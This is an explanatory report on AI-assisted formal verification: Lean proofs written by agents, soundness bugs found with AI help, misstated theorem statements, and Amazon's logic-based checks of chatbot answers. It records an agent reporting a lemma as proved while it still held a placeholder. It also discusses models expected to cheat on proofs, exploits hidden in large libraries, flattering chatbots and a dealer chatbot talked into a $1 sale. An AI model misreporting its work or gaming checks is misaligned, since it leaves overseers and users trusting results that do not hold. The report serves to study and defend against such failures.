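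The agents' progress reports weren't fully reliable. One agent reported a lemma as proved when it still contained a "sorry", though it found and fixed this in its next step. The researcher had a short checklist for every milestone: no "sorry", no use of compiled code in place of the kernel, only the expected axioms, and no change to the statement. Asking a different agent to look for flaws in the claim also took little effort and worked well. A beginner could learn to use this checklist in an afternoon, but deciding what the statement should be takes far more training.

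*Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for Linux, which lets people load small programs into the core of the operating system once a verifier has judged them safe. Some useful programs are safe for reasons the verifier can't work out, and Keel checks proofs that supply the missing reasoning. The researchers set the goals, designed the checker and worked out the theorems and lemmas themselves. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon then helped write the code and the Lean proofs. AI tools also looked for bugs in BCF, another checker of this kind, by comparing its code with the team's specification. The researchers confirmed each bug themselves, for example with an input that triggered it or by reading the code.

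CC describes a larger project, evm-asm, for the virtual machine that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. By May 2026 it had about 1.8 million lines of Lean and proofs for more than 52 of the machine's instructions, and AI agents were making 200 to 600 changes a day. CC warns that a proof about the addition instruction doesn't protect a financial contract that uses addition from attack. The contract can give money to the wrong person even if every instruction is correct.

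### Comparing the cases

Most of these accounts come from people who built the systems or who promote the tools behind them. People rarely publish failed attempts, so these cases show what is possible but not how often such attempts succeed.

| Case | Who wrote the specification | Who wrote the code | Expertise on hand | Time and known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois, 2025 | Claude, from a published paper, under supervision | No program, only a theory | The paper's co-author | About half the plan, probably slower than by hand |
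| lean-zip | Claude, from Morrison's prompts | Claude, from the C original | A core developer of Lean | About two months, no price published |
| AlphaProof Code | Researchers and AI models, with experts reviewing all of it | Signal's engineers | Cryptographers and verification researchers | Four weeks, price withheld |
| Lean Squad | AI agents | The projects' own developers | The researcher who designed the workflow | Almost no human labour, no price published |
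| *SafeJIT* | AI agents, with one researcher guiding | Almost entirely AI agents | One researcher | Four weeks, no price published |
| *Keel* | The researchers | The researchers, with AI help | The researchers | No figures published |

Few of the reports give prices. Galois' researcher estimated that a useful coding-agent subscription costs $20 a month, and access to the best model perhaps $100. De Moura mentions that Anthropic spent under $20,000 on agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, but nobody has proved that compiler correct. Lean's June slides report that verifying a safety check in the programming language Move came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimate of five to six months. The work still needed human insight.

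*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports the machine time and tokens used at each stage by a largely automated system for verifying C libraries. In every benchmark, writing proofs took over 82 per cent of the machine time and 88 per cent of the tokens, the unit AI companies usually charge by. This need not contradict DeepMind's statement that most of the effort went into specifications, because DeepMind was presumably counting the work of people, who now spend most of their time deciding what to prove.

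Machine time will probably keep getting cheaper for anyone with a subscription, but expert judgement about a specification is still scarce, which is a problem for ordinary users. Every project in the table had an expert close by. Lean Squad is the closest to something an untrained programmer could run alone, because the user doesn't have to supply a specification. That programmer could make good use of the bug reports, but couldn't tell which of the 1,200 theorems were worth having.

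## Reported failures: accepted proofs that did not show what was claimed

The two bugs in lean-zip were in code that its theorem did not cover, so the theorem still held. In other reported failures, someone presented a proof that Lean had apparently accepted, but the proof did not show what they claimed. Sometimes the checker had accepted an invalid proof. In other cases the proof was valid, but the theorem in the file was not the one the author had in mind.

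A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. One is enough to prove anything. Suppose a bug in Lean lets someone prove that 0 = 1. It follows that "either 0 = 1 or the Riemann Hypothesis is true". Lean can also prove that 0 is not 1, so the Riemann Hypothesis must be true. The same steps would prove that the Riemann Hypothesis is false.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

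The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI help. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's official kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day (Lean, 2026). De Moura wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

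Kumar apparently used the bug to make a point. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a blog post from September, says he used it "cheekily" in launching his company. The company relies on Candle, a proof checker that he helped write and that comes with a proof of its own correctness. According to the post, anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could find the cheat, and so could Claude.

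The bug was in how the kernel handled new data types that users define from existing ones. The kernel builds a simplified internal version of some nested definitions, and it could leave out part of the original without checking it. A malformed expression in that part would then go undetected by the kernel. Lean does check that part when it reads ordinary source code, so only a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug. De Moura classes it as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

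Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug and failed to check a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof passed the older version of nanoda because that version accepted the kind of malformed expression the proof contained. The current version would have caught it. Lean4lean would not have helped, because its code for such definitions was ported from the official kernel.

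The two bugs were unrelated and in different checkers, but they were found a week apart. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggests that both bugs were found then because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

### Other bugs found with AI

Other discoveries support Breitner's explanation. In March 2026 a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which he had found using the company's internal models. Lean's release notes from 22 July to 21 August describe eight definite soundness bugs in all.

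In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post on the Collatz case, Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson says that many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, have had such bugs.

The table covers the five Lean bugs whose detection the release notes describe in the most detail. Most of the table's content comes from the notes for the 21 August release (Lean, 2026).

| Fault | Reported or found by | What the other checks did |
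|---|---|---|
| A definition could contain a stray variable | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| Part of a nested definition went unchecked | Kumar, with AI help | Comparator with the official kernel missed it, and current nanoda caught it |
| Stored answers depended on the order of earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| The kernel skipped a safeguard when it should have rejected an expression | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean is believed not to have the bug |
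| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Checkers that don't use the runtime were not affected |

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a failure with a different cause. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting a very short "proof" of the theorem. While testing GPT-5.6 on code review, the company had found a fault in a function that extracts a piece of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty piece, but the compiled version gave the whole text. Since Lean lets a proof use compiled code for a calculation, one could prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

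The kernel worked correctly. The proof relied on trusting the compiler, and Lean recorded that assumption as an extra axiom. The command that lists a theorem's axioms therefore shows four, where there should be at most three. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it.

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on Lean's public forum, Boris Alexeev said that he had unknowingly posted proofs that used compiled code. Niels Voss listed earlier incidents in the same discussion. In April 2025, for example, a forum member noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were false. A bug in an old version of Lean had let a failed search step fill a gap with a "sorry" without warning. Listing the axioms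 would have exposed these proofs too.

The DeepSeek case is the most relevant to people who rely on AI-written proofs, because the DeepSeek researchers presumably believed their proofs, whereas Kumar and Trail of Bits knew that theirs were false.

### How far extra checks help

Comparator checks an export that contains no code to run, so it stops attacks that depend on running hostile code next to the kernel, such as one using Hulin's bug. It doesn't stop tricks in the definitions themselves, because the export includes those definitions. The notes for version 4.33.0 of 10 August (Lean, 2026) list five definite soundness bugs. Two of them, including the Collatz bug, affected people who used Comparator without an external checker.

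A second checker helps with these, but by less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation suits accidental errors, but someone trying to deceive the checkers will look for a bad proof that both accept. Programmers can also make the same mistake twice, as the fourth row of the table shows. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false disproof needed two separate bugs, but that people must keep both checkers up to date.

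Checkers with their own correctness proofs, such as Candle and con-leche, should avoid most of these bugs. In September the unfinished proof for lean4lean still had a gap for nested definitions, the area in which the Collatz bug occurred. Even a complete proof wouldn't cover everything the checker runs on. The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, which any checker written in Lean also uses. Attackers could exploit the counter on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Some official Linux releases of Lean had also included an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, with bugs that could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases.

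*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists who disagree about how well all this will hold up. One of them, Max, wins if, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the forum, and they take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. He expects this because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has repeatedly produced models that cheat.

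Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects models to cheat, but he thinks the community would catch them sooner. Exploits tend to need unusual commands that are easy to search for, and they are brittle. When someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. His argument is fairly convincing for kernel bugs in short files. But he worries about a small exploit in a very large library, and he acknowledges that he has said little about misleading theorem statements.

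### When the theorem is the wrong one

Newcomers regularly bring proofs of famous conjectures to Lean's forum. Lean rejects many of them, so they don't prove even a misleading theorem. In July 2025, Sweeney (2025) asked in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* about a 140-line proof he had seen online. After forum members repaired its references to Mathlib, Lean reported 32 errors. The theorem statement was also false because it did not exclude 0, which halves to itself and so never reaches 1.

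A placeholder in a project on the Riemann Hypothesis caused a less visible problem. In May 2025 González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a Lean proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to another condition. An equivalence can be useful, since anyone who then proved the other condition would have proved the hypothesis. González, who says he is self-taught, asked for feedback. Michael Rothgang read the code and found that it defined the zeta function like this:

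For every complex number *s*, ζ(*s*) = 0.

A comment in the code called this a placeholder. González replied that the placeholder belonged to an earlier version, but Johan Commelin pointed to a file in the current version that still contained it.

The actual value of ζ(2) is π²/6, or about 1.645, but the placeholder makes it 0. Since 2 is neither 1 nor a negative even number, it then counts as one of the zeros covered by the Riemann Hypothesis, which requires their real part to be 1/2. The real part of 2 is 2, so the hypothesis is false under this definition, and proving that takes a few lines. Proving that another condition is equivalent to the hypothesis would then show only that the other condition is false too. Lean could correctly accept such a proof, but the result would have nothing to do with prime numbers.

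The code also used "admit", which is another way to write "sorry". González later posted a version that he said contained neither and built without errors. Rothgang found that some files were missing and that the project didn't load Mathlib. The build had produced no errors because it checked almost nothing. This is an easy mistake for a beginner to make, since a build can finish without an error message whether it checks everything or nothing.

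Published formal statements can have similar faults. In January, Freeman (2026) asked the forum about a claimed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*). There was no complete Lean proof, so members examined a formal statement of the problem from a public collection. The statement was roughly that either smooth solutions always exist or they break down.

Tomas Skrivan noticed that the first half required the time at which a solution ends to be infinite, but the definitions made that time an ordinary number, which cannot be infinite. The first half was therefore always false. The second half was roughly the claim that some solution cannot be extended to a later time. But the definitions let the user choose the region that the fluid occupies, including an empty one. Any equation about "every point" holds in an empty region because there are no points to check,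 so one could always supply a longer-lasting solution. Mirek Olšák wrote short proofs that both halves were false, and Lean accepted them.

Skrivan worried that an AI system might find this shortcut and bury it in a lot of reasonable-looking mathematics. A user who followed good practice by taking the statement from the public collection could then have a valid proof that established nothing about fluids.

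### The standards that experts proposed

Rute (2025) had proposed an officially supported checker in May, and Voss thinks this may have inspired Comparator. In December, Rute argued that the Lean community still had no clear notion of what counts as a correct proof when the author might be mistaken or an AI system might have cheated. He wanted clear guidance for people who claim to have proved a theorem, more testing of Comparator, and "challenge files" containing the trusted statements that Comparator needs for open problems.

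The guide *Did you prove it?* already covered part of the first request. It warns that defining and naming the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean doesn't prove it, and that calling something "TheRiemannHypothesis" doesn't make it the Riemann Hypothesis. If Mathlib doesn't contain the statement, the Lean community requires a Lean expert to confirm that it matches the claim. Alexeev thought the guide should say more about wrong statements, which he considers the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

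*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a growing collection of open problems stated in Lean, which could serve as challenge files. But Joseph Myers said that in December 2025 the collection relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting definitions that were not yet in Mathlib. A collection also helps only people who use it. A forum member was surprised that the Collatz proof of July 2025 had misstated the conjecture when a standard version existed. Lean's public leaderboard of harder formalisation tasks combines the two precautions. People review each new problem, and Comparator checks the solutions.

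Elliot Glazer suggested a website where anyone could paste in a proof of one particular conjecture and learn the first thing wrong with it. This would suit ordinary users well, since they would never have to write or read the statement, but it would work only for conjectures that experts had already stated. Timothy Chow distinguished these from ordinary lemmas in ordinary papers, where an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the written one. He suggested leaving that harder problem aside for now. Glazer thought the best advice for such a referee was probably to consult a Lean expert.

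Kevin Buzzard doubted that guidance would reach the people who most need it, since they believe a chatbot that has learned to flatter them. Patrick Stevens therefore proposed a button that copies the guide, so that users could paste it into the chatbot and have the chatbot criticise its own proof. This would take almost no effort to try, but nobody in the discussion reported testing it.

In January 2026 Rute wrote that experts would quickly expose a bad proof of a famous problem, and that he worried more about little theorems that nobody would examine.

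### What an ordinary user could notice

Error messages are the easiest sign to spot, but people sometimes overlook them. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major problem because Lean mostly accepted his proof, with only a few red underlines left. Extra axioms are almost as easy to find. A beginner can copy one command from the guide and compare its output with three axiom names, without understanding what they mean. This check would have caught the DeepSeek proofs and the Trail of Bits "proof".

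A user who knows the subject might notice a wrong definition by trying it on a known case. Someone who checked the project's value for ζ(2) would have seen 0 and known something was wrong. But they would have to think of checking, and a definition that is only slightly wrong may give the right answer in familiar cases. People who don't know what ζ(2) should be can't use this test.

Nobody without training would notice a kernel bug from the proof itself. The Collatz disproof attracted attention because the conjecture is famous, and a false proof of an obscure lemma would not have. But kernel bugs are probably the smaller problem for ordinary users, since one fix protects everyone who installs the new version, whereas wrong statements have to be found one at a time. Lean (2026) explains in the September release notes that all three of Selsam's bugs require deliberately constructed input, so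 people who check only their own ordinary code are unlikely to run into them.

These reports do not establish how often either kind of failure occurs. People found eight soundness bugs in a month partly because they had begun to look harder. Wrong statements become public mainly when their authors post them, and a person whose chatbot says that the proof is complete may never show it to anyone. The audit of CLEVER faulted about half of the reference specifications, but that rate covers only one benchmark. Estimating the rate in everyday use would require a random sample of the proofs that AI systems write for untrained people, and experts to read every statement in it.

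## Deployed checks of AI-written text: rules translated into logic

Everyone in those disputes could open a Lean file, even if they couldn't judge it. An employee who asks her company's chatbot whether she qualifies for parental leave gets only a sentence in ordinary language, which a proof kernel can't check.

Whether "you qualify for parental leave" is true depends on the company's rules and on how long the employee has worked there, so somebody has to supply both before logic can be used to check it. Once someone has translated the rules, the facts and the sentence into a formal language, a computer can prove that the sentence follows from the rules and facts, that it contradicts them, or that it does neither.

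The main product that does this is Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, through which companies use AI models. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), customers in the United States and Europe could use the product from August 2025. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method that November in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An, Bayless and colleagues, also mostly at Amazon, give fuller results in another version under the same title. People who talk to a chatbot that uses the product use formal verification indirectly.

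### From a handbook to a verdict

A company starts by uploading a document, such as its staff handbook. A language model splits the text into passages and turns each into variables and rules. A variable is a named fact or quantity, such as "tenureMonths", with a description in words. A rule connects variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example, here in plain notation:

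If isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave.

Someone at the company then reviews the result. Reviewers who can't read logic can see each rule as an English "if ... then" sentence. Fixed templates produce these sentences, so a language model can't distort them. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the statements in the handbook that support it. Reviewers can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or judge whether situations generated by the solver could really occur. As with sorting, a case is easier to judge than a formula. AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), recommends starting with generated situations unless the reviewer is an expert in logic.

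When a customer or employee later asks the chatbot a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims. An SMT solver checks these against the rules and returns a verdict. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the product doesn't block anything itself and that the company's own software decides whether to show the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

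### An employee with ten months' service

Suppose the handbook reads "employees qualify for parental leave after twelve months' service". An employee tells the chatbot that she has been there for ten months, and it replies that she qualifies. The obvious translation of the handbook is a single rule:

R1: if tenureMonths ≥ 12, then eligible

The conversation becomes a premise and a claim:

P: tenureMonths = 10
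C: eligible

The verdict depends on the answers to two questions.

| Can the rules, the premise and the claim all be true? | Can the rules, the premise and the opposite of the claim all be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable (the rules leave it open) |
| No | No | Impossible (the rules or premises conflict) |

With R1 alone, the answer to both questions is yes. R1 applies only from twelve months on, so an employee with ten months could be eligible or not without breaking it. The verdict is "satisfiable", and the chatbot's mistake hasn't been exposed. Anyone reading the handbook would understand "and not before", but the formula leaves that out. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends adding a rule of this kind when a policy fails to prohibit a wrong answer:

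R2: if tenureMonths < 12, then not eligible

Since 10 is less than 12, R2 makes the employee ineligible. This contradicts C, so the verdict is now "invalid". The product also returns R2 as the rule that the answer broke, and the chatbot can use this to correct its answer.

The troubleshooting guide contains a small specification error of its own. In one example, the source document requires "12+ months", but the corrected rule requires more than 12. An employee with exactly 12 months meets the written requirement, but the rule doesn't make her eligible. The guide's matching negative rule covers everyone with 12 months or fewer, so with both rules the solver would prove that she is not eligible. A reviewer who tested exactly 12 months would notice the error.

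### A correct deduction about the wrong claim

The solver checks only the translation. AWS warns that a model may turn "2 years" into tenureMonths = 2. The solver would then use R2 to prove that an employee with two years' service doesn't qualify. The deduction would be correct, but it would apply to someone with two months' service.

That mistake leads to a correct answer being rejected, but it does more harm when a mistake leads to a false answer being accepted. For example, the employee with ten months' service might write that she has been there for 44 weeks. If the model omits the conversion from weeks to months and records tenureMonths = 44, it follows from R1 that she qualifies, and the chatbot's false answer gets the verdict "valid".

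Amazon has two defences against mistranslation. Companies can put instructions in a variable's description, such as to convert years into months. The product also has several language models translate the same text, and uses the solver to check whether their translations mean the same thing. In the setup that An and colleagues describe, three models have to agree by default. If two write 44 and one writes 10, the verdict is "translation ambiguous". If all three write 44, the translation gets a perfect confidence score, even if 44 is wrong. Independent kernels have the same weakness, since they can also agree on a wrong result. The three models also read the same variable description, so a vague one could mislead them all.

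Some of the text may not translate into logic. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the verdict may be "valid". The product would probably list the phrase as untranslated, and AWS tells customers to treat that as a warning, but the customer's own software has to act on it. The solver also doesn't check whether a premise is true. An employee who says fourteen months when the true figure is ten will get an answer marked valid for the false figure.

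### What the solver adds

Given a correct translation, the solver can find combinations that a language model misses. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of value and come in batches of five. Using credits reduces the senior discount to 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

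Without credits she would pay $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both approved the chatbot's answer on the assumption that a smaller discount couldn't help. The solver found that she can get in by using credits. The fee is then $38.125. She covers $15 of it with credits that cost her $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or $35.34 with tax.

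This result assumes that the tax applies only to what she spends. If it applied to the whole fee of $38.125 and nothing else changed, she would need $35.94 and the chatbot's answer would be right. The solver can't determine which reading the park intended.

### How Amazon measured 99 per cent

The launch announcement promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" without explaining how AWS had measured it. In the research paper, the figure above 99 per cent is for what Amazon calls soundness:

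soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals) / (all decisions)

An and colleagues tested the product on 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 99.4 per cent. A program that rejected every answer would score 100 per cent on this measure. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, so they also report how many correct answers the product approved, which was 169 out of 1,131, or 14.9 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

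The table compares the product with some alternatives that Amazon's researchers ran on the same questions. The last row is arithmetic.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's product, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Amazon's product, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 50.2% |
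| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based method | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 37.4% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 33.0% |

An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a conversation will end in a wrong approval. An employee who sees an approved answer needs to know instead how likely that answer is to be wrong. In the test, about 1 in 18 approved answers was wrong. A third of the test answers were deliberately wrong, so the figure would be lower for a good chatbot. If a chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time and the product's error rates stayed the same, about 1 in 160 approved answers would be wrong. The same calculation gives 1 in 120 for the language model acting as judge, which would approve almost four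 times as many correct answers as the product.

On these figures, an approval from the logical check is only slightly more reliable than one from a good language model. But the logical check also lists the rules behind each verdict, so an auditor can check the reasoning, and it was much less likely to approve an unsupported answer after repeated revisions. The researchers had a model revise each rejected answer up to ten times, using feedback from the method that had rejected it. For 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, Amazon's product eventually approved one answer, while the four other methods approved between 9 and 14.

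The researchers tested rules that no person had reviewed, which probably made the product look worse than it would in careful use. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, human review raised the share of correct answers that the product approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The review took several hours. But the study had only 62 test cases, and the researchers kept only about a third of them separate from the review.

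The wrong answers in the main test were also artificial. The researchers made them by removing conditions from correct answers, reversing them or merging contradictory ones, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes. They haven't released this test set. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of the product.

### Other measurements of translation

Research on translating language into logic reports both better and worse results, depending largely on how clear the original text is. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the light stays red until someone presses the button". It achieved 96.4 and 100 per cent accuracy on two strict test sets, but the researchers had removed 48.43 per cent of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. A company can't discard the unclear rules in its handbook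 in the same way. For driving laws, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, as with the fake doctor's note.

Some methods often fail to produce any translation. In Amazon's comparison of its system with earlier methods, LINC could not formalise the text in 696 of 1,689 attempts (41 per cent), and Logic-LM failed in 68 per cent. These failures are at least visible. *VeriCoT* (2025), which checks the steps of a model's reasoning, uses a language model to create new terms when the existing ones are insufficient, and marks a step as untranslatable after repeated failures. The new terms should leave fewer steps untranslated, but nobody has reviewed them, whereas Amazon's customers can review their variables in advance.

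How much a mistranslation matters also depends on how the system uses the translation. For *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), researchers checked 108 translated proof steps by hand and found that the model sometimes left out a condition established earlier, among other mistakes. In their system, such a mistake wastes time but can't make a wrong result count as proved. When a system checks a chatbot's answer, the translation directly affects the verdict. *Prove What You Can* (2026) warns that a single unsound or missing step can reverse a conclusion, and proposes checking small steps separately instead of translating the whole problem at once.

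Designers must also decide what to do when the rules leave a question open. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) describes a standard method for deciding whether a patient can join a medical trial. A model translates the criteria and the patient's notes into logic, and the patient counts as eligible if the solver finds no contradiction. For example, a 52-year-old passes a minimum age of 18. But if the trial excludes people who take a certain drug and the notes don't mention medication, the patient also passes, because there is no contradiction. Amazon's product would return "satisfiable" in this case and wouldn't treat it as an approval.

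### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

A wrong answer about leave can be corrected before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent may act immediately. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), a talk by a well-known designer of programming languages, proposes that agents should never act step by step on their own. An agent would first write its whole plan as a program in a simple logical language. A separate verifier would then check the program against the company's rules, and the plan would run only if it passed.

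Meijer's example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell him a car for $1. In Meijer's design, the business rules amount to a table of permitted deals, and the agent's plan amounts to a table of proposed ones. The verifier checks that every proposed deal is permitted. Suppose the dealer's lowest price for a model is $40,000. The solver searches the plan for a deal below that price and finds the one at $1, so the verifier rejects the plan. The agent can easily try again. Meijer would use the same search for a counterexample to stop an agent from spending money without permission or sending a user's typed text to a website.

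This design avoids one weakness of checking text. The solver examines the same program that runs, so the agent's answer needs no separate translation that could introduce errors. But a model still translates the user's request into a specification, and Meijer says companies must formalise their business rules first. He calls the design "watertight", which can be true only relative to those rules. He also claims that anyone who understands SQL, the common language for querying databases, can understand his notation, but most car salespeople would not meet that condition. The talk presents the design and some examples but reports no tests or use by companies.

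Amazon has since announced AWS Greenlight, a product with a similar purpose. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) reports that Greenlight, in preview in December 2026, converts a company's policies into rules for that company's agents. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) adds that Greenlight enforces the rules from outside the agent's environment, and that Delta Air Lines is working with it on rebooking flights. Both reports rely on presentations at Amazon's own conference, so they are evidence that companies are interested, but not that the rules are right or that the product stops bad plans.

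### Who writes the rules

The employee who asks about leave never sees R1 or R2. Someone in human resources has to approve them, and that person is usually untrained in logic too. The reviewer may also have a lot to read. Amazon's researchers converted a 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Reading those rules once, at one minute each, would take about 24 hours, and rules that look right separately can still conflict.

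Ryanair's policy contained such a conflict. Under its opening rule, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. The exceptions, including one for people the airline refused to let board, appear much later. The automatic translation turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so a correct answer about a passenger denied boarding got the verdict "impossible". Lawyers and programmers have designed formal languages with exceptions built in, such as Catala for legislation, but people have to write the law in those languages.

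The reviewers also had to settle questions that the policy left open. Under the policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether that includes people who took the delayed flight. Neither a logician nor a language model can answer that, so someone at the airline has to decide.

The company has to keep maintaining the rules after launch. If it shortens the qualifying period for leave from twelve months to six and nobody updates R1 and R2, the solver will keep proving that employees with ten months' service don't qualify. In June 2026 AWS added automatic ways to improve a policy, but *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) makes clear that the results still depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. The company at least has a reason to maintain the rules,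 since it may have to honour a wrong answer.

Most text that people ask AI systems for has no such owner or rulebook. The same employee may ask whether she should take her leave now or wait until spring, how to tell her manager, or whether the policy is generous compared with other firms. For the first two questions, the handbook can rule out some options, such as a date before she qualifies, but choosing among the rest is up to her. The last question has a factual answer, but finding it would take a survey of other employers.

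## Controlled experiments: students, programmers and business users

The human resources employee who approves Amazon's rules can read each one as an English "if ... then" sentence. Researchers can test whether she would notice a wrong rule by running an experiment in which they know in advance which rules are wrong. Benchmarks and case reports can't show this.

Experiments on AI help with verification tend to be small, and they often measure whether trained people can get code to pass a verifier. People do much worse at judging whether a specification or an explanation is right.

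### Students finishing a proof

For *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) recruited 14 of the 16 master's students on a formal-methods course at the University of Porto. The students had just finished the part of the course on Dafny. They had 30 minutes for each of two problems, one about a queue and one about a tree of numbers, and could use ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for only one of them. The researchers varied which problem came with ChatGPT and which problem came first. They could then compare each student's work with and without ChatGPT, which helps when there are only 14 students.

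Both problems had two parts. In the first, students received a formal specification and wrote code to meet it, for example to remove and return the first item in the queue. In the second, they received only a description in words, such as "add an item to the end", and had to write both the specification and the code. The researchers marked the answers out of 20.

| Average mark out of 20 | With ChatGPT | Without | Difference |
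|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1: code, from a given specification | 19.52 | 9.90 | 9.62 |
| Part 2: specification and code, from words | 15.26 | 8.82 | 6.44 |
| Whole problem | 17.39 | 9.36 | 8.03 |

All 14 passed with ChatGPT, and five passed without it. The paper also reports an average gain of 5.04 points, but this looks like an error, since its confidence interval (4.59 to 11.47) is centred on 8.03. Even a gain of 4.59 points would be a big improvement.

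ChatGPT helped less when students had to write the specification. In part 2, students using ChatGPT scored about three points lower on the specification than on the code.

Students could score well without finishing a proof, because the researchers gave credit for each step. Only seven of the 14 got a fully verified answer to part 1 without substantial work by hand, and only two did for part 2. One student wrote no code unaided and scored zero, then scored 19 with ChatGPT for a program that Dafny did not verify. A teacher can reasonably give such work a nearly perfect mark, but the student still had no guarantee that the program was correct.

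The five best students all gave ChatGPT the full definition of the data structure, and three of them asked about one part of the problem at a time. Weaker students more often told it which approach to take. One kept asking for lemmas after ChatGPT got stuck, and the answers became more and more convoluted. Another student pasted in the whole file with the words "solve this" and got both parts of the tree problem right on the first attempt. A third sent a similar prompt and also got a correct answer, but did not realise it was correct and told ChatGPT to change it.

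Seven students trusted ChatGPT's answers and seven didn't. Only two said they trusted the answers because Dafny could check them. Another said they had to trust ChatGPT because they were not comfortable in Dafny. The student who went from zero to 19 still distrusted ChatGPT.

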